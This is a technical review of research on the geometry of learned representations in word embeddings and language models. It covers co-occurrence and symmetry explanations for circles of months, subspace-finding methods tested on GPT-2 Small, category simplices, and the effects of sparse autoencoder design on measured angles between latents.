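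Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(j − i), with C(d) = C(−d). Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. Now take a wave with k cycles per year, whose value at month j is cos(θj), where θ = 2πk/12. Multiplying it by M gives, for month i,

Σⱼ C(j − i) cos(θj) = Σ_d C(d) cos(θ(i + d)) = cos(θi) × Σ_d C(d) cos(θd)

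The last step expands the cosine of the sum, and the sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d). Multiplying the wave by M therefore only rescales it, so it is an eigenvector of M. The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue. If these two waves are the strongest components and have one cycle per year, plotting one against the other puts the months in order around a circle.

Four seasons make a small example. Let the entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.5 for opposite ones:

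| Component | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

Two-dimensional embeddings keep the cosine and sine components, which place the seasons a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 0.87. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the constant component, so the alternating component comes third, after the cosine and sine. This component raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, bending the circle into a saddle. For the months, a wave with two cycles per year produces the undulation that Prieto and colleagues saw.

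Symmetry guarantees that the components are waves, but they form a circle only if co-occurrence also falls as the interval between seasons grows. If neighbouring seasons had the entry −0.5 and opposite seasons 0.1, the alternating component would have an eigenvalue of 2.1 and the other two would each have 0.9. The strongest component would then group spring with autumn and summer with winter.

### How well real text fits

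Karkada and colleagues measured M on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. Co-occurrence between months fell roughly exponentially with the time between them. The predicted circle matched both the months' embeddings and their representations inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The same theory predicts a rippled, open curve for historical years and map-like patterns for US states.

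The geometry is also irregular where the statistics are irregular. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusually large number of Wikipedia articles. "May" sits off the circle of months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in the language model it moves back onto the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

The theory predicts the absolute sizes of the components less well, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative ones as positive. The proof also covers only word embeddings, which learn from pairwise co-occurrence alone. For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible link. It finds that the average effect of attention over a large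 corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics, and argues that this helps explain the apparent influence of those statistics on real models.

### Removing the months' co-occurrence

If the circle came from the months' co-occurrence with one another, removing that co-occurrence should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing their 25,000 × 25,000 co-occurrence table, although they describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. For every pair of months, they set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ, which makes the entry zero, as if the months were independent. They left the other entries alone and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited table.

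After the edit erased the co-occurrence between months, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out "May" because of its other meaning.) The Gram matrix of their embeddings closely matched the original co-occurrence.

Their explanation is that many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. In their model, the time of year is a latent (hidden) variable that makes each seasonal word more or less likely. If words are otherwise independent, how often two seasonal words co-occur depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The latent variable therefore produces the translation symmetry across all seasonal words, far beyond the twelve months. A thousand seasonal words have a million co-occurrence entries, and the edit changes only 144 of them. Karkada and colleagues prove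 that the effect of such an edit on the strongest components shrinks to zero as the number of seasonal words grows.

The four-season example shows how the other words restore the circle. Suppose each season has a helper word, such as "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski", with the same entries as the season itself, and every entry between season names is then set to zero. The two strongest components are still a cosine and a sine, and the season names still lie in order on a circle, though its radius is 0.58 instead of 0.87. With ten helpers per season, the radius is 0.80.

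Karkada and colleagues tested this with real words. They recovered the circle from a table of only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. The error in the reconstructed circle fell as they added more words to the months, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They chose the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings aligned with those of the months, so the experiment shows that such words are enough to produce a circle, but not how much of the natural circle comes from them.

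Compression also matters. A model with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the edited table exactly, including its zeros, but a model with 1,000 keeps only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern across the whole vocabulary fills in the missing entries.

Deleting the sentences would be a harsher test than editing the table, because months that almost never appeared together would have entries near −2, the lowest possible value, instead of 0. Deletion would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested deletion on a different structure, the analogies in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They removed the sentences that contained both words of a pair from an analogy, and the analogies still held. *On the Emergence of Linear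 Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar result from editing the table, with little loss of accuracy.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

The claim that pairwise co-occurrence determines geometry is ambiguous. The experiment supports it if it means that the geometry depends on the full table of co-occurrences between all pairs of features, because the edited embeddings were still computed only from a pairwise table. But the experiment contradicts the narrower reading, that the angle between two features depends on how often those two occur together, because the months kept their arrangement after all information about their co-occurrence with each other was removed from the table.

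How often two features occur together still determines how much error their overlap causes, as in the calculations for isolated pairs. But in a large vocabulary, co-occurrence may not determine whether training makes them overlap, because their directions also depend on hundreds of other words.

It is less clear whether this robustness extends to the toy model, which has a ReLU. If months never occurred together, they would form an exclusive set, and a model with a ReLU could store them in opposite directions with little increase in loss. The word embeddings have no ReLU, so they lack this benefit. Retraining the bag-of-words autoencoder on text without any co-occurring months would test whether seasonal words are still enough to arrange the months in a circle.

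Transformers trained on artificial facts also learn similarities between items that never appear together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorize, one link at a time, a graph of many separate paths leading out from a central point. The first and last points of a path never appeared in the same training example, but their embeddings were closer to each other than to those of points on other paths.

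They also found such geometry without weight decay or dropout, and in models that could have memorized the links without arranging the embeddings. Narrow layers and weight decay, which Prieto and colleagues emphasize as reasons why related features share directions, seem unnecessary in these sequence models.

### Other symmetries

Months have the symmetry of a clock face, but other families of words have different ones. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to any symmetry group, a set of moves that can be combined and undone. If applying the same move to both words never changes their co-occurrence, the embeddings consist of the group's basic patterns, which mathematicians call irreducible representations. For the months these patterns are sines and cosines. Other groups predict other shapes:

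| Words | Moves that leave co-occurrence unchanged | Predicted shape |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Shifting both by the same interval | Circles |
| Major and minor chords | Transposing both, or exchanging major and minor by inversion | Interleaved circles of major and minor chords |
| Stars and constellations | Rotating the sky | A sphere, with further wave patterns over it |

For chords, Storan and colleagues used 371 Bach chorales. The symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in co-occurrence among the 24 major and minor chords. In the strongest plane, the chords followed the circle of fifths, the standard ordering of keys in music theory, and the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.98. The theorem guarantees this result for embeddings computed from statistics that have the symmetry, but not for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.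 Storan and colleagues found the same structure in ChordBERT, with a similarity of 0.91.

Earlier work found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere in the first three components, followed by groups of five and seven components with finer patterns, called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these groups in the predicted order in five of seven language models, though the groups were less cleanly separated than in the theory.

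This evidence fits the theory but does not establish that co-occurrence is the cause. Storan and colleagues used the Gram matrix of the activations as a substitute for co-occurrence in the models' training text, which they did not measure. Any Gram matrix that depends only on angle has spherical harmonics as its components, whatever produced it. They found a weaker version of the sphere in embeddings from four stargazing guides, with a similarity of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled labels. But they chose those guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrence statistics tracked positions in the sky. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed no such relationship.

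### Circles without correlated inputs

A network may also arrange its inputs in a circle because its task requires that arrangement. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle, and a linear readout can recover the number. Plotting inputs by two value-coding features can produce a map or a circle even without superposition.

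They trained two small networks on tasks of this kind. The first added whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so the sum starts again from 0 after 112. The second received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and chose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than any other two.

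Both networks still learned ordered shapes. In the addition network, the numbers formed circles, which are useful because the sine and cosine of a sum can be computed from the sines and cosines of the numbers being added. In the city network, the embeddings formed a map. Prieto and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict the coordinates of some cities from their embeddings, and it predicted the coordinates of cities left out of its training with an R² of 0.98.

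To check that the networks used these values, they ablated parts of the embedding space, replacing the activations there with their mean:

| | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value-coding subspace removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Keeping only the value-coding subspace discarded over 90% of the dimensions. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for directions and 0.9% for addition. The networks therefore relied mainly, but not entirely, on the values. Although accuracy fell only slightly, discarding the other dimensions raised the loss on city directions more than fivefold.

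### Telling the two origins apart

When the origin of a shape is unknown, Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape reflects co-activation. They attribute the circle of months to superposition because it matches how often months occur together, and the city map to value-coding because no such co-occurrence pattern underlies it.

The test works for Prieto and colleagues' examples because they designed the tasks to have uncorrelated inputs. In real text, a match between the geometry and co-occurrence is ambiguous. December appears near January in text because the two months are close in time, so a model that needed to represent the time of year would learn much the same circle as one that only compressed word statistics. Prieto and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

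In the edited table, the months were uncorrelated with one another but still formed a circle because they co-occurred with other words. Someone who tested only the months would see this mismatch and wrongly attribute the circle to value-coding. To avoid that error, the test would have to include every word that might carry the same information.

The distinction between data and task is also less clear in language models. In the city network, the inputs are uncorrelated, but the correct answers contain all the information about the map. A language model's inputs and correct answers both come from the same text, so learning co-occurrence is part of the task.

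Another approach is to test how a model uses the shape. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months in a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 rather than by rotating around the circle. It uses the same neurons as for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8" into a different month question, the model tended to answer "February". So this calculation, at least, is probably not the reason for the circle.

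*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether points between the days on a similar circle of weekdays have any meaning. If the circle encoded time as a continuous value, Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but stating the time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the representation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted.

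Weekdays in ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters, with little between them. We would expect this from seven presence-coding features whose arrangement comes from word statistics. A value-coding feature that takes only seven values could also produce it, since the numbers in the modular addition network are also separate points on a circle.

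## Exclusive groups, clusters and circles in trained language models

Researchers have measured several shapes in trained language models, including circles of months and weekdays. These measurements come closest to testing whether real networks arrange their features as the small models do, although most of the researchers were studying other questions.

### What the small models predict

If language models behave like the small models, four things should follow:

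- Features that often occur together should be nearly perpendicular, as in the 2022 toy models, or point in similar directions, as in the narrow bag-of-words models.
- Mutually exclusive features should share a subspace, and separate groups of them should have perpendicular subspaces.
- Features that a model has no room to keep apart should merge into one direction.
- Separately trained models should group the same features in their polysemantic neurons, which are neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

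The first prediction, about features that often occur together, is hard to disprove because it allows any angle between them from 0° to 90°. In the small models, the angle depends on how crowded the features are. Nobody knows how crowded they are in a language model, because nobody knows how many features it has. The evidence would clearly count against the prediction only if features that often occur together pointed in opposite directions.

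It is also unclear what it means for features to occur "together" in a language model. The toy model has one activation vector per input, but a language model has one per token, and two features interfere only if both are active on the same token. "Monday" and "Tuesday" often appear in the same paragraph but never as the same token, so they are correlated across paragraphs even though they are exclusive across tokens. The first two predictions can therefore both apply to them.

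### Neighbourhoods of related features

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, most studies estimate them with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, though 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token.

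Anthropic's researchers plotted the latents with UMAP, in this study and in an earlier one of a one-layer model, and saw neighbourhoods of latents with related meanings. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these neighbourhoods with the nearly perpendicular features of the 2022 toy model. The neighbourhoods look more like the clusters of words in the bag-of-words models. But the plots don't show whether nearby latents occur together, and UMAP can exaggerate groups.

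Li and colleagues therefore measured co-occurrence directly. They took an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran the model on 50,000 documents. They divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. From these counts they computed the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, and used it to sort the latents into a few groups without using the latents' directions.

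The groups still matched the geometry. With two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. Li and colleagues checked the match in two ways:

- They sorted the latents again, this time by the similarity of their directions, and compared the two groupings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels.
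- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

Latents with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients, though this relationship was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Four other measures of co-occurrence also identified the group for code and mathematics, but phi matched the geometry best.

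These results show that directions are almost certainly related to co-occurrence. But the number of standard deviations measures how unlikely a result is by chance, not how strong the relationship is, and with thousands of latents even a weak relationship can be highly significant.

The latents in a group could still be nearly perpendicular. Suppose each latent has a tenth of its squared length along one shared direction and is otherwise unrelated to the others. Any two of them then have an inner product of about 0.1, which is an angle of 84°. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.02, so a classifier could easily pick out the group. The contrast between clusters in a language model and the 2022 toy model may therefore be smaller than it looks.

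The blocks are a bigger problem for the first prediction. Two latents that each fire on a random 1% of tokens, but never on the same token, would still appear together in about 85% of blocks. Li and colleagues chose long blocks to find latents that fire in the same documents, so their groups reflect shared topics. These groups cannot show how a model arranges features that are active on the same token, which are the only ones that interfere. The phi coefficient is also poor at identifying exclusive latents, because it is barely below zero for sparse features that never occur together.

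The clusters could also arise without interference. Latents for code may share a component because later layers treat all code alike, for example by raising the probability that the next token is code. The autoencoder may also have included a general "this is code" feature in many separate latents.

Li and colleagues found a second pattern that resembles the bag-of-words models. The variance of the latents' directions falls as a power law from one principal component to the next, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. In layer 12, the hundredth component has only about 11% as much variance as the first, whereas the variance of random directions would be spread almost evenly across components. A model that projected its features onto the leading components of the data would also have uneven directions, but Li and colleagues say they have not explained why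 any of this structure forms.

### Looking for exclusive groups

Huang and Hahn designed a method to search language models for exclusive groups like those in their toy models. They argue that such groups are pervasive in language. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it cannot be Bob. A model might store each variable, such as the previous token or the subject, in its own subspace, with one feature for each possible value.

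Their method, neighbor distance minimization, needs only a model's activations:

1. Rotate the activations and cut the rotated coordinates into blocks. Each block is a subspace perpendicular to all the others.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbour within each block, ignoring all other coordinates.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller.
4. Every few thousand steps, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, and merge the pairs that share too much. Stop when no pair does.

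To see why this can work, imagine a three-dimensional space with one exclusive group of three features in a horizontal plane and another group of two on the vertical axis. Only one feature from each group is active at a time, so activations projected onto the horizontal plane all fall on three lines. Projecting onto a wrong subspace, such as a vertical plane, mixes the two groups, and the points spread across the plane. For 10,000 points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00015 on three lines of length 1 and about 0.005 in a square of side 1. In toy models with known groups, the method found subspaces close to the correct ones.

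### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn then turned to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 768 dimensions. Other researchers had already worked out which parts of it carry out two simple tasks, and what information those parts pass on. In the first task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The five tests ask whether each of these pieces of information sits in a single subspace:

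| Test | Layer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Which token came just before |
| 2 | 6 | Where the repeated name first appeared |
| 3 | 8 | The same position, at the end of the sentence |
| 4 | 8 | The repeated name itself |
| 5 | 9 | The last two digits of the starting year |

For each test, they ran the model on an altered prompt, with the names swapped or the year changed to 1701. They copied the activations of one subspace from that run into the original run and measured how much the output changed. If one subspace holds the information, only copying that subspace should change the output. In the fifth test, copying one subspace of 64 dimensions lowered the total probability of valid years by 30 percentage points. Copying the next most important subspace lowered it by five points.

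They summarized each test with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all the subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. A partition could score well trivially by having one huge subspace that holds everything, so they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. These are the averages over the five tests:

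| Way of dividing the space | Unadjusted | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, smallest subspaces given the most variance | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest subspaces given the least variance | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
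| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn treat a score above 0.6 as satisfactory. Their method has the highest overall score, but its lead over the autoencoder clusters comes almost entirely from the two adjusted measures. Without adjustment, the clusters score about as well on average, and better on the third and fourth tests.

The score of 0.71 is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings and chose the best one on these same five tests. The settings scored from 0.52 to 0.71, with an average of 0.63. Still, 22 of the 24 beat the best result from autoencoder clusters, which was also chosen from several settings, so the choice of setting explains only part of the margin. The score also depended on the text used to collect the activations. With OpenWebText, which is similar to GPT-2's training data, the best score fell to 0.61.

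### What the subspaces contain

These scores show that particular pieces of information are concentrated in particular subspaces. They do not show that the features within a subspace are mutually exclusive. Huang and Hahn themselves give another reason for the method to work, based on a quantity called total correlation:

total correlation = (sum of the entropies of the subspaces) − (entropy of the whole space)

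Entropy measures how spread out the activations are, and shorter distances between neighbours mean lower entropy. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so reducing the distances within subspaces reduces the total correlation. The method therefore looks for subspaces that are as independent as possible. Huang and Hahn note that seeking independence justifies the method even if exclusive groups are uncommon in real models.

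Like exclusive features, two features that are always active together with similar values share a lot of information, so the method would tend to put them in the same subspace. Subspaces full of correlated features can therefore also get a high score. Every rotation produces perpendicular blocks, so it is not a discovery that the subspaces are perpendicular.

Inspecting individual subspaces gives better evidence for exclusive groups. The method found 11 subspaces in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. Huang and Hahn took activations from each one and looked at which other texts produced similar activations there. One 96-dimensional subspace mostly encoded the current token. Others encoded the previous token, the position in the text and the topic, and two had no clear meaning.

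Tokens are exclusive because each position holds exactly one. GPT-2 has more than 50,000 of them, so a subspace that distinguishes most tokens in 96 dimensions must hold many exclusive features in superposition. Four other subspaces also carry information about the current token and its neighbours, but all five together have only 512 dimensions. This supports the second prediction, though superposition is almost unavoidable with so many tokens and so few dimensions. Topics are a weaker example of exclusive features because a text can have more than one.

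Huang and Hahn also tried two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. They had no detailed map of how these models work, so they used prompts in which two sources of knowledge conflict. One prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" for the model to complete. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

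Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time, but it did so every time when Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person. This subspace seems to carry remembered facts. A second subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying from the prompt. Some subspaces in Gemma were similarly selective, while ordinary PCA and random rotations mostly gave subspaces that affected both recall and copying. This is further evidence that the method separates independent kinds of information, but the experiment does not test whether the features inside each subspace exclude one another.

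### Categories as simplices

Words for kinds of animal seem a natural place to look for exclusive features, since no animal is both a mammal and a bird. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studied such categories in the output layer of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. Each token has a vector in this layer, and the model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with the final activation.

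Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they looked for a vector that had the same inner product with every word in the category and an inner product of zero with all other words. They estimated the vector from some of the category's words and tested it on the rest. Its inner products with the held-out words were close to the expected value for most noun categories, and its inner products with random words were close to zero. The method failed when they shuffled the token vectors among the words.

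The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Differences within a category are perpendicular to the category's vector, so the line from "mammal" to "bird" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues prove that this holds if the vectors exist, because making a text more about animals should not make mammals more likely relative to birds. The proof does not involve how often the words occur together.

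The simplex seems to fit the second prediction, but it saves only one dimension. In the toy model, m dimensions can hold at most m + 1 features if every inner product is negative, and a simplex centred on the origin reaches that limit. Four categories still take up three dimensions, so a simplex is much less crowded than the subspaces in Huang and Hahn's toy models.

A more serious objection comes from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, in which Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this structure. Five categories made of random, unrelated objects also formed a simplex. The animal categories still formed one when the researchers replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. Words for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

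They trace this to two causes. First, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Second, Park and colleagues whiten the token vectors, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. Whitening pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular, and once they are perpendicular, any grouping of the words has the geometry in the theorem.

For example, suppose six tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the first three, with vectors a, b and c, are called "bleggs". The vector for "blegg" is their average, v = (a + b + c)/3. Then v·a = v·b = v·v = 1/3, so v is perpendicular to both a − v and a − b. The category passes the test even though it is meaningless. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues show that the result should still hold approximately.

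This criticism does not apply to the test on held-out words, because random vectors would not predict which new words belong to a category. So the output layer contains directions for real categories, but the simplex adds little evidence about how a model arranges them. Whitening is an especially poor choice for studying co-occurrence because it gives the leading components of the data the same variance as the rest, and in the bag-of-words models those leading components make related words point in similar directions.

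### Days, months and years

The circles avoid this problem because they appear in the activations without whitening. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them with an automatic search that grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the leading principal components. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in two others. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

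Engels and colleagues asked whether such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature. By their definition, it is one only if no rotation splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how far each was from splitting in either way. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They had already noticed these three by eye, and they do not know why the search found so few other groups they could interpret.

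The circles bear on both of the first two predictions. The seven days are exclusive at any one token, so it makes sense that they share a plane. But exclusion cannot explain their order, because if only one day is ever active, shuffling the days around the circle would not change the interference. The order matches how often the days and months appear near one another in text, and other seasonal words keep the months in order in word embeddings even without direct co-occurrence between months. A simple reading is that exclusion lets the days share a plane with little interference, while the statistics of the surrounding text determine where each day goes.

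The order could also help with calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, but it still has the circles. A circle can therefore form in a model that can't do such sums. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. These models therefore get the day or month from the plane, although later work on Llama found that it then adds ordinary numbers rather than rotating around the circle.

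Gupta and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a model treats the days as exclusive even when a text mentions two. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and examined the activation on the final full stop. The activation stayed near one day or the other, rather than halfway between them, where it would lie if both days were equally active. When a sentence favoured neither day, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the circle, but no further towards the other day.

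This is how an exclusive group should behave, with one feature active at a reduced value instead of two at once. But the exclusion could come from the model's attention, if attention mostly copies one of the two days to the end of the sentence. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so other circles and curves may behave differently.

### Merging and shared neurons

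The third and fourth predictions need different experiments from these, because methods that start from activations are badly suited to finding merged features. If a model writes two properties along a single direction, a sparse autoencoder will probably give them a single latent, and a researcher will see one feature where the small models would have two. A missing latent is also weak evidence of merging, because the model may keep two features apart even when the autoencoder does not. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger autoencoders to show up.

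A direct test would instead start with two properties that almost always occur together in the training text. Researchers would write new texts that contain only one of them and check whether any classifier can identify from the activations which one is present. If none can, the model has kept only what the two have in common. The toy models suggest looking for this in the narrowest models, among pairs that rarely appear apart. Researchers would also need to show that the model had seen enough examples of each property alone to learn the difference.

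The prediction about polysemantic neurons matters most in practice, since Elhage and colleagues worried that co-occurrence would make such neurons look the same in every model. Similar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B show that the two models have similar angles between features. This does not confirm the prediction, because neurons are the coordinate axes of a layer, and the angles do not determine how the features line up with those axes.

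Shi and colleagues use rotations to show that the angles between features don't determine which neurons respond to them. If two perpendicular features each lie along the axis of one neuron, each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, although the features are still perpendicular. Two models could therefore have the same Gram matrix and still group different features in their neurons. For the same reason, although the geometry of Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers became more alike from one training run to the next, this doesn't settle whether their neurons group the same features.

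To answer this question, researchers would have to train the same language model from several random starting points, identify the features that each neuron responds to, and check whether the same groups recur more often than expected by chance. They would also have to measure which features occur together on individual tokens, because the groups could recur simply because the models share an architecture and a training set, even if co-occurrence plays no special role.

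## What sparse autoencoders reveal and distort

Most measurements of feature geometry in language models use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is itself a small network that learns to reconstruct its input, so correlations in the data also affect the directions of its latents. Two latents may point in similar directions because the language model stores two features that way, or because the SAE mixed two perpendicular features.

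An SAE takes an activation vector h and gives each latent a value zᵢ, which is zero for most latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its value and adds up the results to get the reconstruction ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. The directions usually have length 1. A tied SAE also uses dᵢ in the encoder to compute zᵢ, while an untied SAE uses a separate encoder vector wᵢ.

### How much latents interact in practice

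The most careful measurement comes from Costa and Tolooshams. They call the average interaction between two latents (overlap × co-activation frequency × average product of values) effective interference. It comes from expanding the squared length of the reconstruction:

‖ĥ‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zᵢzⱼ

The average of (dᵢ·dⱼ)zᵢzⱼ over all inputs is the effective interference of latents i and j.

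Suppose two latents have an inner product of 0.2 and are active together on 1% of tokens, with values 3 and 2. On those tokens, the squared length of their combined contribution is 9 + 4 + 2 × 0.2 × 6 = 15.4, compared with 13 if they were perpendicular. Their effective interference is 0.2 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.012. If their inner product were 0.8, the angle between them would be 37° instead of 78°. But if they were then active together on only 0.1% of tokens, with the same values, their effective interference would be 0.0048, less than half as much.

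Costa and Tolooshams call positive effective interference "constructive", but they use the word differently from Prieto and colleagues. They mean only that two contributions add up to a longer reconstruction, which may be closer to the true activation or further from it.

The SAEs were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active per token. In tied SAEs without biases, the total squared overlap between latents rose during training, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak.

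The rise in overlap is not very surprising, because the directions start out random, and 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions have a total squared overlap only about 5% above the minimum possible. Almost any structure that training adds will increase that total.

The drop in effective interference is more informative, though a change in any of the three factors could cause it. After training, the latents that activated together most often and most strongly had overlaps near zero. The remaining overlap was mostly between latents that rarely interact, similar to the toy model with two correlated sets of ten features.

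In untied SAEs of the same activations, by contrast, many of the latents that were often active together had positive overlaps. Interactions between latents amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length when counted without regard to sign, and 15–25% after positive and negative interactions cancelled. Publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, all of them untied, also showed substantial interference.

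Since tied and untied SAEs describe the same activations, the angles between co-active latents depend partly on the SAE's design. The untied version reconstructs the activations better. In one of the four SAE designs tested, it left 8.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.8% for the tied version. But better reconstruction does not prove that its latents are closer to the network's features.

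### Why tied latents become perpendicular

Take a tied SAE without biases, and an input h on which exactly two latents are active. Let ρ = d₁·d₂ be their overlap. Their values are z₁ = d₁·h and z₂ = d₂·h, and the loss is half the squared error, which expands to

L = ½‖h − z₁d₁ − z₂d₂‖² = ½‖h‖² − ½(z₁² + z₂²) + ρz₁z₂

The middle term rewards both directions for turning towards h, which also brings them closer together. The last term pushes them apart when both values are positive, because the SAE counts whatever they share twice. To see which effect is stronger, take the gradient with respect to d₁:

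g₁ = (ρz₂ − z₁)h + z₁z₂d₂

Because d₁ keeps length 1, only the part of g₁ perpendicular to d₁ can turn it. The inner product of that part with d₂ gives the rate at which a training step changes ρ:

(ρz₂ − z₁)(z₂ − ρz₁) + z₁z₂(1 − ρ²) = ρ(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) = ρ‖z₁d₁ − z₂d₂‖²

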